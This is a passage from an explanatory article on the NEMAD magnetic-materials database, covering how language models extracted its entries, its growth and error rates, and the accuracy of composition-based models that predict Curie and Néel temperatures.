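To get there, it has to connect "B" in the table with "sample B" in the text, put x = 0.5 into the formula, and take the meaning and unit of each number from the column headings. A script can then convert the temperature by adding 273. For the thermoelectric database, the group wrote a script of this kind to standardise the units after extraction. The article ends up as two entries:

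| Composition | Curie temperature | Coercivity | Space group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fe₅SiB₂ | 783 K | 90 Oe | I4/mcm |
| Fe₄.₅Co₀.₅SiB₂ | 713 K | 120 Oe | I4/mcm |

A likely error is to record both rows as Fe₅₋ₓCoₓSiB₂ without filling in the value of x. The team's prediction models need the proportion of each element, which nobody can calculate without that value. Fe₄.₅Co₀.₅SiB₂, for example, has eight atoms in its formula, so it is 56.25% iron and 6.25% cobalt. An entry that still contains x is useless for training, although a script can find it by searching for "x" in the formula.

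Other mistakes leave no such trace, so someone would have to go back to the article to notice them. Sundaram and colleagues describe a bias in which models attach a value to whichever compound a sentence mentions first. In this example, Fe₅SiB₂ might receive sample B's temperature, 713 K, which is wrong but believable. The model might also lose the column heading and record 440 °C as 440 K. The alloy would then appear to lose its magnetism below the team's 500 K threshold, although the article reports a temperature more than 200 K above it.

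Tables remain difficult even for capable models. Sundaram and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 extracted data from tables on polymer composites. It identified the compositions with an accuracy of 91% to 95%, depending on the form of the input and on whether missing answers counted. But when the value, unit and measurement conditions all had to match exactly, its F₁ score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.42. A database can therefore have nearly all its formulas right and still contain many wrong numbers.

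Some errors start in the article. Experimenters often report the nominal composition, which is what they weighed out before melting, and the finished sample can differ from it. When it does, even a perfectly copied formula gives the database the wrong composition for that sample.

### From 26,706 to 67,573 entries

The revised version of NEMAD has 67,573 entries, 40,867 more than the first, an increase of about 150%. Downloading more articles may not be the main explanation. Sundaram and colleagues report that the entries came from 40,000 candidate articles, the same number the team gave for the first version. If that is right, the average rose from 0.67 entries per candidate article to 1.69. But the team may have kept the article count from the older text without updating it.

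*Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* describes a looser inclusion rule, under which any one magnetic property is enough. This rule could account for much of the growth. Many researchers who study magnetic powders and thin films report coercivity and magnetisation at room temperature without heating the sample to its Curie temperature. The team had already included both properties in its prompts for the first version, then discarded the records that lacked a transition temperature. It could have restored those records without processing any new articles.

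The historical sources that the same study mentions may have added more. Older material often exists only as scanned pages, which the XML parser could not handle. After the pilot, Zhang and colleagues had proposed handling such pages with optical character recognition, which converts pictures of text into text, or with language models that accept images directly. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers suggested that the model behind the project could help modernise library holdings by converting images to rich text. They may already have used it on scanned sources for NEMAD, but the article doesn't say so.

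In the first version, the team wanted to add journals from other publishers, such as the American Physical Society, because they thought Elsevier's journals under-represented research on antiferromagnetic oxides. The two later accounts do not say whether they did so or which language model they used for the revised database. GPT-4o is a reasonable guess, since the team had already rebuilt the workflow around it. A newer model could also have found more materials in the same articles, raising the number of entries per article.

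If the looser rule accounts for most of the database's growth, the number of Curie temperatures in NEMAD may have risen by much less than 150%. An entry with only a coercivity is useful to someone comparing hard and soft magnets, but it adds nothing to the training data for a model that predicts Curie temperatures.

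## What does the database contain, and how accurate is it?

In the first version of NEMAD, each entry has fifteen fields, and many of them are blank. Itani and colleagues list them as follows (crystal and lattice structure, two separate fields, share a row here):

| Field | Unit | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical composition | – | The formula, as text |
| Curie temperature | K | Where a ferromagnet loses its order |
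| Néel temperature | K | Where an antiferromagnet loses its order |
| Curie–Weiss temperature | K | A value fitted to measurements above the ordering temperature |
| Crystal structure, lattice structure | – | Descriptions of how the atoms are arranged |
| Lattice parameters | – | Dimensions of the crystal's repeating unit, as text |
| Space group | – | The crystal's symmetry |
| Coercivity | Oe | The opposing field needed to demagnetise the material |
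| Magnetisation | A/m | Magnetic moment per unit of volume |
| Magnetic moment | μB | Strength of the moments, in Bohr magnetons (roughly the moment of one electron) |
| Remanence | A/m | Magnetisation left after the outside field is gone |
| Susceptibility | None given | How strongly the material responds to a weak field |
| DOI | – | The source article |
| Experimental | Yes/no | Whether the article is experimental |

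The released data have gained columns since then. Burganova and colleagues counted 19 features in October 2026. The type of magnetic order may be one of the additions, because the working file for *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* has 27 columns for magnetic class.

### Reading the fields

The Curie–Weiss temperature, θ, is the least familiar of the three temperatures. Well above its ordering temperature, a magnetic material usually has a susceptibility χ of about

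χ = C/(T − θ)

where T is the temperature and C is a constant for that material. Researchers measure χ at many temperatures and fit this formula to find θ. A positive θ means that the interactions mostly favour parallel moments, and a negative one means that they mostly favour opposite moments. Negative values are therefore legitimate in this column.

In a simple magnet, θ is close in size to the ordering temperature. A large gap between the two usually indicates competing interactions. Burganova and colleagues searched NEMAD for antiferromagnets with such a gap, measured by the ratio f = |θ|/T_N, where T_N is the Néel temperature. A compound with a θ of −300 K and a Néel temperature of 30 K has a ratio of 10. Its interactions are strong enough to produce order at a few hundred kelvin, but because they compete, order appears only at 30 K.

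The database mixes two systems of units. Coercivity is in oersteds, from the older system, while magnetisation and remanence are in amperes per metre. One oersted is about 80 amperes per metre. Laboratories often report magnetisation per gram of sample instead, and converting that to a value per unit of volume requires the density, but the database has no density column. Magnetic moments are ambiguous because papers may give them per atom or per formula unit. For a compound with three iron atoms in its formula, 2 μB per iron atom and 6 μB per formula unit describe the same magnet. Susceptibility per unit of volume is a pure number in both systems, but its value differs between them by a factor of about 12.6.

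The "Experimental" field describes the article as a whole, so a calculated value could be marked "Yes" if an experimental paper cites it for comparison.

Graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as a network of neighbouring atoms, need the coordinates of every atom. Schoener and colleagues point out that NEMAD doesn't have these. Its space groups and lattice parameters give the symmetry and size of the repeating unit, but in most crystals they don't fix where each atom sits inside it. Itani and colleagues write that the structural fields are necessary for building more advanced models such as graph neural networks, but Schoener and colleagues had to take the coordinates from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which is based largely on X-ray and neutron measurements.

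### Searching and downloading the data

The team hosts the database at nemad.org, where Itani and colleagues write that users can explore the materials, look up the details of each one and retrieve the data. Training a model requires the data in bulk, and several outside groups have obtained thousands of records.

Searches by formula can miss entries, because the composition is stored as text and authors write the same compound in different ways. Fe₂CoGe and CoFe₂Ge are the same composition, as are FeCo and Fe₀.₅Co₀.₅. Burganova and colleagues also found comments about particle size, synthesis conditions, isotopes and sample shape mixed into the names of many materials. They had to remove these before software could read the formulas.

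The temperature columns have a similar problem. Itani and colleagues list them as numeric, but some of the articles gave a range, and the team used the midpoint for training. *Explainable AI for Curie Temperature Prediction in Magnetic Materials* (2025) started from the first version's 26,706 entries and removed those with non-numeric temperatures. Before sorting the downloaded table by Curie temperature, it is worth checking that column for text.

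### Types of material

Itani and colleagues classified the first version's entries by their temperature columns. About 65% were ferromagnets, and about 33% had only a Néel temperature and so counted as antiferromagnets. Around 3% had both temperatures, usually because the material changes from one magnetic order to another as it warms. Dysprosium, for example, is ferromagnetic below about 85 K and has spiral antiferromagnetic order from there up to about 180 K.

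This sorting classes ferrimagnets as ferromagnets. In a ferrimagnet, neighbouring moments point in opposite directions but have different strengths, so they cancel only partly. Like ferromagnets, ferrimagnets lose their magnetic order at a Curie temperature. Examples include magnetite and the cheap ferrite magnets in loudspeakers. *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* confirms that its selection from NEMAD included ferrimagnets.

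Itani and colleagues suggest that alloys help explain why ferromagnets are so common in the database. Metals can mix in endless proportions, each counted as a separate composition, and iron-rich alloys are likely to be ferromagnetic. The 65% therefore partly reflects what researchers chose to make, and it would be a poor estimate of how common ferromagnetism is among magnetic compounds in general.

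The temperature statistics refer to the 11,923 distinct ferromagnetic compositions:

| Curie temperature | Share | Approximate number of compositions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 300 K | 51% | 6,100 |
| 300 to 600 K | 27% | 3,200 |
| Above 600 K | 22% | 2,600 |

The paper gives the 22% as a share of "the compounds", but the poster by Itani and colleagues specifies ferromagnetic compounds. About 2,600 compositions above 600 K is a substantial number for training a model, and 22% is a larger share than the 15% in Belot and colleagues' training table.

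The entries cover 84 elements. Iron, cobalt and nickel are common, and manganese, lanthanum, strontium, copper, boron, aluminium, chromium and cerium also appear often. About 40% of the compounds contain three elements, and most of the others contain two, four or five.

The share of compounds without rare earths would be more useful in the search for cheaper magnets, but Itani and colleagues write only that there is "a huge number" of such compounds. Burganova and colleagues sorted part of the released data this way and found no rare earths in 39% of compounds with a usable Néel temperature and 41% of those with a usable Curie–Weiss temperature. Their study concerned antiferromagnets, though, and the share among ferromagnets could be quite different.

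All these percentages except the rare-earth figures describe the first version. They probably changed in the revised version, if only because its looser inclusion rule admits entries with no transition temperature. The original sorting method can't classify those entries as ferromagnets or antiferromagnets.

### How many different materials?

Itani and colleagues describe the database's 26,706 entries as materials "uniquely defined by chemical composition, structural detail, and magnetic properties". By that definition, one compound counts as two materials if two papers report slightly different structural details or magnetic properties for it.

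A better estimate, based on the team's training data, is that the first version covered roughly 17,000 compositions, with an average of about 1.6 entries each. To train a model to recognise magnets, the team combined the database's compositions with 11,389 non-magnetic compounds from the Materials Project, which gave 28,168 unique entries. Subtracting the non-magnetic compounds leaves 16,779 magnetic compositions. The separate lists for predicting temperatures contain 11,923 ferromagnetic and 5,389 antiferromagnetic compositions, or 17,312 in total. The difference of 533 is probably mostly due to compositions that are on both lists.

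Hand-made databases also contain repeats. *MagTrace* (2026), a study of how the literature on a material's magnetic order changes over time, counted 2,447 entries in MAGNDATA in October 2026. It excluded 169 without a plain formula and found 1,558 compositions among the remaining 2,278, or about 1.5 entries per composition.

A composition isn't quite the same as a material. Depending on how its atoms are arranged, Fe₂O₃ can be hematite, which is essentially an antiferromagnet, or maghemite, a ferrimagnet once common in recording tape. Counting by composition merges the two, and averaging their properties would describe neither. It also splits alloys into separate entries. Ten mixtures of iron and cobalt in one paper count as ten compositions, although many researchers would call them a single alloy system.

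At 1.6 entries per composition, the revised version's 67,573 entries would cover about 42,000 compositions. The real number could well be lower, because many of the added entries may be coercivities and magnetisations for well-known magnets, which would add few new compositions.

### Why one study counted 33,000 records

Burganova and colleagues describe NEMAD as providing "more than 33 000 records", about half the number in the journal article published a year earlier. (They also screened about 67,000 compounds, but those came from the Materials Project, and the resemblance to NEMAD's 67,573 entries is a coincidence.)

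They may have used a copy made between the two versions of the preprint. The team had said it would keep enlarging the database, and 33,000 is a plausible intermediate size. The 19 columns fit this explanation, since the first version had only 15.

Burganova and colleagues may instead have counted only part of the revised database, such as the entries with a transition temperature. The looser inclusion rule might have raised the number of those entries only from 26,706 to about 33,000. But they present 33,000 as the number of records in NEMAD and don't call it a subset, so it seems somewhat more likely that they used an older copy.

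Despite the extra records, they had Néel temperatures for 3,942 compounds after cleaning, fewer than the 5,389 the New Hampshire team had used from the first version. This is partly because the cleaning removed compositions with conflicting values.

Schoener and colleagues report another set of totals. After matching NEMAD to crystal structures by composition, they had 11,292 entries with Néel temperatures and 8,213 with Curie temperatures, so antiferromagnets now outnumber ferromagnets. These totals are not counts of NEMAD's rows, because one row can match several structure files, while an alloy with unusual proportions may match none. A study that uses NEMAD should therefore give the date of its copy and the number of rows before any matching or cleaning.

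### The check of 200 records

Itani and colleagues tested the first version's accuracy by checking 200 randomly chosen records against their original articles. They report an "overall precision" of 97%, compared with 72% to 73% for the rule-based Cambridge datasets.

If 0.97 is the share of records that were entirely correct, six of the 200 sampled records contained errors. For a sample of that size, the 95% range for the whole database is about 0.94 to 0.99. Even 0.94 would be a large improvement on the older tools. At 0.97, about 800 of the first version's 26,706 entries would be faulty, and the 95% range puts that number between about 370 and 1,700.

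The figure could instead be the share of individual values that were correct. "Overall" hints at this, since it might combine separate results for composition, temperature, coercivity and so on. The main text doesn't specify, and leaves the details of the check to a supplement. The difference is large, because an entry with several values has several chances to contain a mistake. If each value has a 97% chance of being right and mistakes occur independently, the chance that an entry with *n* values is entirely right is 0.97ⁿ. The table applies each reading to the revised database, on the assumption that its error rate is the same:

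| What the 0.97 counts | Entries with at least one error | Number among 67,573 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole records | 3% | 2,000 |
| Individual values, two per entry | 6% | 4,000 |
| Individual values, five per entry | 14% | 9,500 |

Mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that reads the wrong row of a paper's table will get several values in the same entry wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer entries. The true number of entries with errors would then be lower than the table's figures for the last two readings.

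The assumption about the revised database is also weakly supported. Potier's announcement gives the new total without an error rate, and a check of the first version doesn't cover the 40,867 entries that weren't in it. Some of the new entries may be harder cases, such as those from poorly scanned historical sources or restored records in which the model had overlooked a transition temperature. If the error rate is 3% for the original entries and 6% for the new ones, the combined rate is 4.8%, or about 3,250 faulty entries.

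A precision of 0.97 also does not measure how much data is missing. Itani and colleagues write that their extraction method has high precision and recall, but they report no recall figure for NEMAD. The nearest measurement comes from the pilot system, which missed about half the usable articles. Giving the model whole articles should have reduced that share, but by an unknown amount. Kelly and Cole did measure recall, so users of their dataset have some idea of how much is missing.

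If the database omits a compound, someone browsing for promising magnets only loses a possible candidate. Omissions matter more to someone checking whether a compound is new, because the model may have missed an earlier report of it.

### What a correct entry can leave out

The database's most obvious gap is its blank fields. The New Hampshire team's dataset of ferromagnets with structural information had 5,176 entries, compared with 11,923 in the full ferromagnetic set. Burganova and colleagues found only 2,378 compounds with a usable Curie–Weiss temperature. *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* includes 1,736 records with both a Curie temperature and a coercivity, less than 3% of the database's 67,573 entries.

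A search for permanent magnets might filter for high Curie temperature, high coercivity and large magnetisation. This would remove every entry missing any of these values, including good magnets for which only the Curie temperature was measured.

A filled field can also mislead, because the first version has no column for measurement temperature, and coercivity and magnetisation can change greatly with temperature. Near absolute zero, gadolinium has a higher magnetisation than iron, but it loses its magnetic order at about 20 °C. A user who ranked materials by magnetisation alone could put gadolinium first.

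The coercivities selected for the soft-magnet study range from 0.01 to 90,000 oersteds. The upper value is well beyond that of ordinary commercial magnets at room temperature. It could be a correct measurement taken at a few kelvin, since some compounds reach such values when very cold, or it could be a mistake, such as the strength of the laboratory's magnet recorded as the coercivity.

The highest Curie temperature in the same data, 1,394.15 K, is easier to explain. It is exactly 1,121 °C, close to the accepted value for cobalt, the element with the highest Curie temperature.

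The first version also has no fields for the sample's form, heat treatment or grain size. Soft, well-annealed iron has a coercivity of about one oersted or less, while very fine iron particles can have several hundred, but both are listed as "Fe" in the composition column. The comments that Burganova and colleagues removed from the names held some of this information. Removing them made the formulas readable but lost details that might have explained differences between entries.

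Curie temperatures also vary from sample to sample, though less. A very thin film usually loses its magnetic order at a lower temperature than a thick piece of the same metal. Researchers also define the Curie temperature differently. Some take the temperature at which the magnetisation falls fastest, while others extrapolate the magnetisation curve to zero, and the results can differ by several kelvin for a single sample.

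The data in *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* included 164 compositions with more than one record. For the typical one, the highest and lowest Curie temperatures were 42 K apart, and the highest coercivity was about four times the lowest. The study lists differences in processing, sample form and measurement conditions as possible causes, along with misread formulas and copying errors. The numbers alone don't show how much each contributed.

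Even this comparison is impossible for most compositions. The study's tests covered 1,686 records from 1,043 compositions, roughly 880 of which had only one record. If that record came from an unusual sample, or if the article contained a mistake, nothing else in the data would reveal it.

A user can follow the DOI to look up the missing details in the article, which is practical for a shortlist of ten compounds. For thousands of entries, the realistic option is to run the language model on the articles again and ask for each measurement's temperature and how each sample was prepared.

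## How do the models predict magnetism from a chemical formula?

The team's main prediction models take only a material's chemical composition as input, although NEMAD records much more. One model predicts whether a compound is ferromagnetic, antiferromagnetic or non-magnetic, and others predict its Curie or Néel temperature. None of them contains an equation from the physics of magnetism. They work because compounds with similar compositions often have similar magnetic properties, so their accuracy on a new compound depends on how closely it resembles those in the training data.

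### Turning a formula into numbers

A model needs a list of numbers of the same length for every compound. For the first version, Itani and colleagues began with 84 places, one for each element in the database, and filled each place with that element's share of the atoms:

pᵢ = nᵢ/N

Here nᵢ is the number of atoms of element *i* in the formula and N is the total number of atoms. Co₂MnSi has four atoms, so cobalt gets 0.5, manganese and silicon get 0.25 each, and the other 81 places get zero. Co₄Mn₂Si₂ produces the same list, so it doesn't matter how an author scales the formula.

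The team then averaged several properties of the elements, weighted by these shares. The mean atomic number, for example, is

Z̄ = p₁Z₁ + p₂Z₂ + …

Cobalt, manganese and silicon have atomic numbers 27, 25 and 14, so their weighted average is 0.5 × 27 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.25 × 14 = 23.25. The other averages cover atomic weight, magnetic moment, electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons in a bond), and group and period in the periodic table.

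Two further numbers describe how evenly the atoms are divided among the elements:

L2 norm = √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

A pure element has an L2 norm of 1 and an entropy of 0, while an equal mixture of four elements has an L2 norm of 0.5 and an entropy of 1.39. Neither number depends on which elements are present, so Fe₂NiAl has the same values as Co₂MnSi. The last two features are the total share of strongly magnetic elements, such as iron, cobalt and nickel, and the total share of rare earths.

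| Feature | Value for Co₂MnSi |
|---|---|
| Shares of cobalt, manganese and silicon | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Mean atomic number | 23.25 |
| Mean atomic weight | 50.2 |
| Mean electronegativity | 1.80 |
| Mean group, mean period | 9.75, 3.75 |
| L2 norm | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 1.04 |
| Share of iron, cobalt and nickel | 0.5 |
| Share of rare earths | 0 |

Everything in the table can be calculated from the element shares and a reference table of the elements, so the extra features add no measurements of the compound itself. They could still help a model recognize similar compounds that share few elements, but the evidence is mixed. Belot and colleagues generated 428 such features, kept the best 20, and got an average error of 70 K, against 69 K with the element shares alone. *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* found that adding them improved Curie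 temperature predictions, but it used a smaller selection from NEMAD, and general facts about the elements probably help more when a model has fewer examples to learn from.

An average can also be misleading. Pure manganese isn't ferromagnetic, but manganese atoms carry a magnetic moment in Heusler alloys such as Co₂MnSi, so a single fixed moment for manganese can't be right in both cases.

### Trees, boosted trees and neural networks

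The team compared three types of model. Two use decision trees, which sort compounds through a series of yes-or-no tests. The first test might be whether the share of iron is above 0.4, and the next whether the share of rare earths is above 0.1. During training, the software chooses the tests that best separate compounds with high temperatures from those with low ones. These tests divide the training compounds into small groups. A new compound goes through the same tests, and its predicted temperature is the average for the group it lands in.

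A single tree fits chance patterns in its training data too closely. A **random forest** combines many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training compounds, with only a random selection of features available at each test. The team averaged 1,000 trees to predict temperatures and took a vote among 500 trees to predict magnetic type.

**XGBoost**, short for extreme gradient boosting, builds its trees one after another, and each new tree predicts the errors that the earlier ones left. The team used 500 trees and added only 8% of each tree's correction, which keeps any one tree from having too much influence. If a training compound has a Curie temperature of 900 K and the current prediction is 400 K, a tree that predicts the 500 K gap perfectly raises the prediction by 40 K, to 440 K. A second such tree closes 8% of the remaining 460 K, and after 50 such trees the gap is under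 8 K.

A **neural network** passes the features through layers of simple calculations. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The team trained 30 networks with eight such layers each and averaged their predictions, which worked better than using one network.

Each tree in a random forest returns an average of training temperatures, so the forest can't predict a value above the highest one it was trained on. It may also give many compounds the same value. *An accelerating approach of designing ferromagnetic materials via machine learning modeling* (Long, Fortunato and colleagues, 2019) lists ten cobalt-rich formulas, from Co₉Fe to Co₁₇Th₂, for which its forest predicted about 1,284 K. The list gives measured Curie temperatures for four of them, all between 1,150 and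 1,200 K. XGBoost adds corrections together and can predict values somewhat beyond its training range, as can a neural network, but neither is reliable there.

The three types of model can disagree widely on a single compound. For Co₂MnSi, the team's XGBoost model predicted 991 K, the neural networks 823 K and the random forest 662 K. The measured value is about 985 K, so XGBoost was off by only about 6 K, but one compound isn't enough evidence for choosing a model.

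### Ferromagnetic, antiferromagnetic or neither?

Because NEMAD contains only magnetic materials, the non-magnetic examples came from the Materials Project. Itani and colleagues trained a random forest on 60% of the combined 28,168 entries, used 20% to choose its settings, and kept the last 20% for testing. The classifier was right about 90% of the test compounds:

| Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
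| Ferromagnetic | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Antiferromagnetic | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Non-magnetic | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Recall here is the share of each type that the classifier labelled correctly, so it mislabelled about a quarter of the antiferromagnets. Itani and colleagues suggest that it had too few examples of them. Chemistry may also contribute, since iron and manganese are common in both ferromagnets and antiferromagnets, and the distance between the atoms can determine which magnetic order forms.

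The non-magnetic compounds raise the overall accuracy of 90% a good deal, because they often contain no magnetic element and are therefore easy to recognise. On the magnetic compounds alone, the recall figures imply an accuracy of about 86%. Long and colleagues, who separated only ferromagnets from antiferromagnets among metallic compounds, reached 82% with composition alone and 86% when they added crystal structure. The New Hampshire classifier is thus about as accurate as theirs on magnetic compounds, the harder part of the task, and covers a wider range of materials.

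Only the classifier's magnetic examples come from first-hand experimental reports, although Itani and colleagues write that all of its training data do. The non-magnetic labels, about 40% of the data, come from calculations in the Materials Project. Many NEMAD entries are alloys with fractional proportions, such as Fe₄.₅Co₀.₅SiB₂, while the Materials Project mostly lists compounds with small whole numbers. The classifier could therefore score well partly by detecting which database a formula came from. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it would inflate the non-magnetic scores.

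### How accurate are the predicted temperatures?

Itani and colleagues report three measures of error. In each formula, y is the reported temperature, ŷ the predicted one, ȳ the average reported temperature and n the number of test compounds:

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |y − ŷ|

root mean square error = √[(1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)²]

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the predicted and actual temperatures. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared difference, so it gives large errors much more weight. R² compares the model with always guessing the average temperature, on a scale where that guess scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

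XGBoost was the best of the three types in the first version for both temperatures. The abstract of the revised version gives new scores:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Curie temperature, R² | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Curie temperature, mean absolute error | 62 K | 56 K |
| Néel temperature, R² | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Néel temperature, mean absolute error | 32 K | 38 K |

After the database more than doubled, the Curie predictions improved only slightly and the Néel predictions got slightly worse. The test compounds presumably changed too, so the second set may have contained antiferromagnets that were harder to predict. Most Néel temperatures are lower and closer together than Curie temperatures, so their smaller prediction error doesn't mean they are easier to predict. R² accounts for this difference in spread.

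The root mean square error for Curie temperatures in the first version was 105 K, much larger than the mean absolute error of 62 K. A few very bad predictions can produce such a gap. If nine predictions miss by 30 K and a tenth misses by 330 K, the mean absolute error is 60 K, but the root mean square error is 108 K. The real errors had a similar pattern, with XGBoost coming within 50 K for 63% of the test compounds. If those predictions missed by 20 K on average, the other 37% must have missed by about 130 K on average. For someone choosing a compound to make in the laboratory, it is more useful to know that predictions are usually within 50 K but sometimes off by hundreds than to know that the mean error is 62 K.

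*Explainable AI for Curie Temperature Prediction in Magnetic Materials* reports a similar result from an outside group, which trained its own composition-based models on a balanced version of the NEMAD data. They reached an R² of 0.85 in cross-validation, which repeats the split until every compound has been in the test set. This makes a mistake in the New Hampshire team's calculation unlikely. It doesn't show how well the models would do on compounds unlike those in NEMAD, because the test compounds also came from NEMAD.

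Errors in the training data also limit accuracy. In *Predicting the Curie Temperature of Magnetic Materials with Machine Learning*, Abedi Orang, Alaei and Oganov (2025) applied the same methods to two datasets. Their best models reached an R² of only about 0.66 on Court and Cole's text-mined data, compared with 0.87 on 2,504 compounds they had checked by hand. The text-mined dataset listed Curie temperatures for materials that aren't ferromagnets, including pure copper. NEMAD's measured precision is much higher than that of the text-mined dataset, which should help, although R² values from different datasets are only roughly comparable.

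A model that uses only composition cannot eliminate all error, even when its data are correct. Three laboratories measured the Curie temperature of NdFe₂ as 328, 453 and 578 K, according to *Machine-Learning Prediction of Curie Temperature from Chemical Compositions of Ferromagnetic Materials*. The model in that study predicted 568 K, which is within 10 K of the highest measurement but 240 K above the lowest.

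### Which features matter?

Itani and colleagues ranked the features by importance. Unsurprisingly, the top ones for Curie temperatures were the share of iron, the share of magnetic elements, the share of rare earths, the average magnetic moment and the share of cobalt. Oxygen ranked high for Néel temperatures. In many oxides, oxygen atoms transmit an interaction between neighbouring metal atoms that favours opposite magnetic moments, and the team takes oxygen's high rank as a sign that the models had picked up this pattern.

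That is a lot to infer from a ranking. Oxygen would rank highly in any collection with many antiferromagnetic oxides, whatever the mechanism. The ranking also splits importance between overlapping features, such as the share of iron and the share of magnetic elements, so each scores lower than it would alone. Results from Abedi Orang and colleagues illustrate how interchangeable the features are. Their model reached an R² of 0.85 using only ionisation energies, the energies needed to remove electrons from an atom, compared with 0.87 using the full set. Ionisation energies identify the elements in a compound, and that alone may explain much of a model's success.

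### Why remove the low-temperature compounds?

About 51% of the 11,923 ferromagnetic compositions had Curie temperatures below 300 K. Training reduces the total error over all the examples, so a model can score well if it is accurate on this large group, even if it is inaccurate on the few high-temperature magnets that the team wanted to find. In the first version, all three types of model underestimated Curie temperatures above 500 K when trained on the full set.

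The team responded by removing 3,674 of the compositions below 300 K at random. This left 8,249, and raised the share above 600 K from 22% to about 32%. They then trained and tested the models again:

| Model | R², full set | R², balanced | Mean absolute error, full → balanced | Root mean square error, full → balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.83 | 70 → 72 K | 114 → 113 K |
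| Neural networks | 0.79 | 0.84 | 63 → 64 K | 118 → 110 K |
| XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.86 | 66 → 62 K | 114 → 105 K |

Itani and colleagues conclude from R² that every model improved. But they tested the balanced models on balanced data, and R² rises when the test temperatures are more spread out, even if the errors stay the same. Judging from the scores, the standard deviation of the test temperatures grew from about 255 K to about 280 K. The random forest's R², for example, rose by 0.03 while its errors hardly changed. For XGBoost, the wider spread explains roughly half of the gain, and smaller errors explain the rest. The balanced test data also contained fewer compounds with low transition temperatures, which are easier to predict, so the models may have improved more than the change in errors suggests.

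Testing both kinds of model on the same hot compounds would show whether balancing helps. Belot and colleagues reported errors for high temperatures specifically, and balancing raised their average error above 600 K by 14 K, to 141 K. They concluded that a model needs the cold compounds to predict the hot ones accurately. Their dataset was much smaller than NEMAD, so discarding compounds was a greater loss. NEMAD may be large enough for balancing to help, but the published scores don't show whether it does.

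Balancing probably also makes the model predict higher temperatures for unfamiliar compounds. Predictions for such compounds drift towards the average of the training data, and removing low-temperature compounds raises that average. A search for high-temperature magnets would then miss fewer of them but produce more false candidates.

### One formula, two crystals

A model that receives only the formula Fe₂O₃ must give the same answer for hematite and maghemite, although their magnetic behaviour differs. Long and colleagues, whose main model also received structural information, predicted a Curie temperature of 939 K for Fe₃Nb in one crystal structure and 374 K in another. If both predictions were right, a model given only the formula would be off by at least 280 K for at least one of the structures.

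In their test, adding structure reduced the mean absolute error only from 60 to 58 K. But only 32 compounds in their data appeared in more than one structure, so the average could hardly have shown the benefit. Their model also predicted the same temperature for two structures of Ni₂MnGa, which they attributed to a lack of such examples.

Itani and colleagues tried a simple version of this. They numbered the seven crystal systems (the broad classes of crystal symmetry) and the 230 space groups, and gave XGBoost these two numbers along with the composition. The mean absolute error fell from 62 to 52 K, and the root mean square error from 105 to 89 K. But the team had to use a different, smaller set of 5,176 entries, whose temperatures were less spread out. R² stayed at 0.86, which means the errors shrank only in proportion to that spread, so the structural numbers may have contributed nothing.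 Other groups have since made a more serious attempt, building models that use the positions of all the atoms.

### Near-identical alloys on both sides of the split

Itani and colleagues chose their test compounds at random, which is standard practice and measures accuracy fairly on new compounds of the same kind as the old ones. But experimenters often make alloys in series. A paper might report ten mixtures of iron and cobalt, each with 5% more cobalt than the last, and a random split scatters them between the training and test sets. With 60% of the compounds in the training set, the chance that a test alloy from such a series has none of its nine relatives there is 0.4⁹, or about 1 in 3,800. Predicting its temperature then takes little more than interpolating between two neighbours.

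Removing duplicates doesn't solve this. The team had reduced its data to distinct compositions, but an alloy with 20% cobalt still counts as distinct from one with 21%. Abedi Orang and colleagues went further by adding up the differences between the element shares of two formulas and dropping one formula if the total was below 0.01. This rule treats Ba₃₃La₆₇Mn₁₀₀O₃₀₀ and Ba₇La₁₃Mn₂₀O₆₀ as duplicates because they differ by 0.008. Two alloys one percentage point apart differ by 0.02, so both would stay.

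The closest test of the problem is in *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys*, which used a selection of records from NEMAD. The average error for Curie temperatures was 83 K with a random split and 114 K when all records of a composition had to stay together in either the training set or the test set. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model tested with the random split also received the type of magnetic order as an input. The records also included many exact repeats, which Itani and colleagues had removed from their own data. On the other hand, even the stricter split left near-identical alloys in both sets.

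Belot and colleagues measured a similar proportional rise in error, from 69 to 90 K, on their second collection of magnets. If the 90 K figure includes compounds that were in both collections, the error on new compounds was even higher. *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* cites a more extreme case as a warning. For superconductors, R² for the logarithm of the transition temperature fell from 0.87 with randomly chosen test materials to 0.30 when researchers held out whole groups of chemically similar materials.

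None of these tests used the New Hampshire team's own models. If their error grew by a third, as errors did in the two magnet studies, the 56 K error in the revised version would become about 75 K. That is a guess, and the error could be much larger for a compound from a chemical family absent from NEMAD.

A large dataset can also contain many compounds that are near-repeats of one another. *On the redundancy in large material datasets* (2023) examined this by training models on part of a dataset, then testing them on randomly chosen entries, the unused data, and materials outside the range of the training data. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Training Data Generation Strategies* (2026), that study found that only about 13–30% of Materials Project entries were informative for composition-based tree models. A random test set from such data consists mostly of materials that the model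 has, in effect, already covered.

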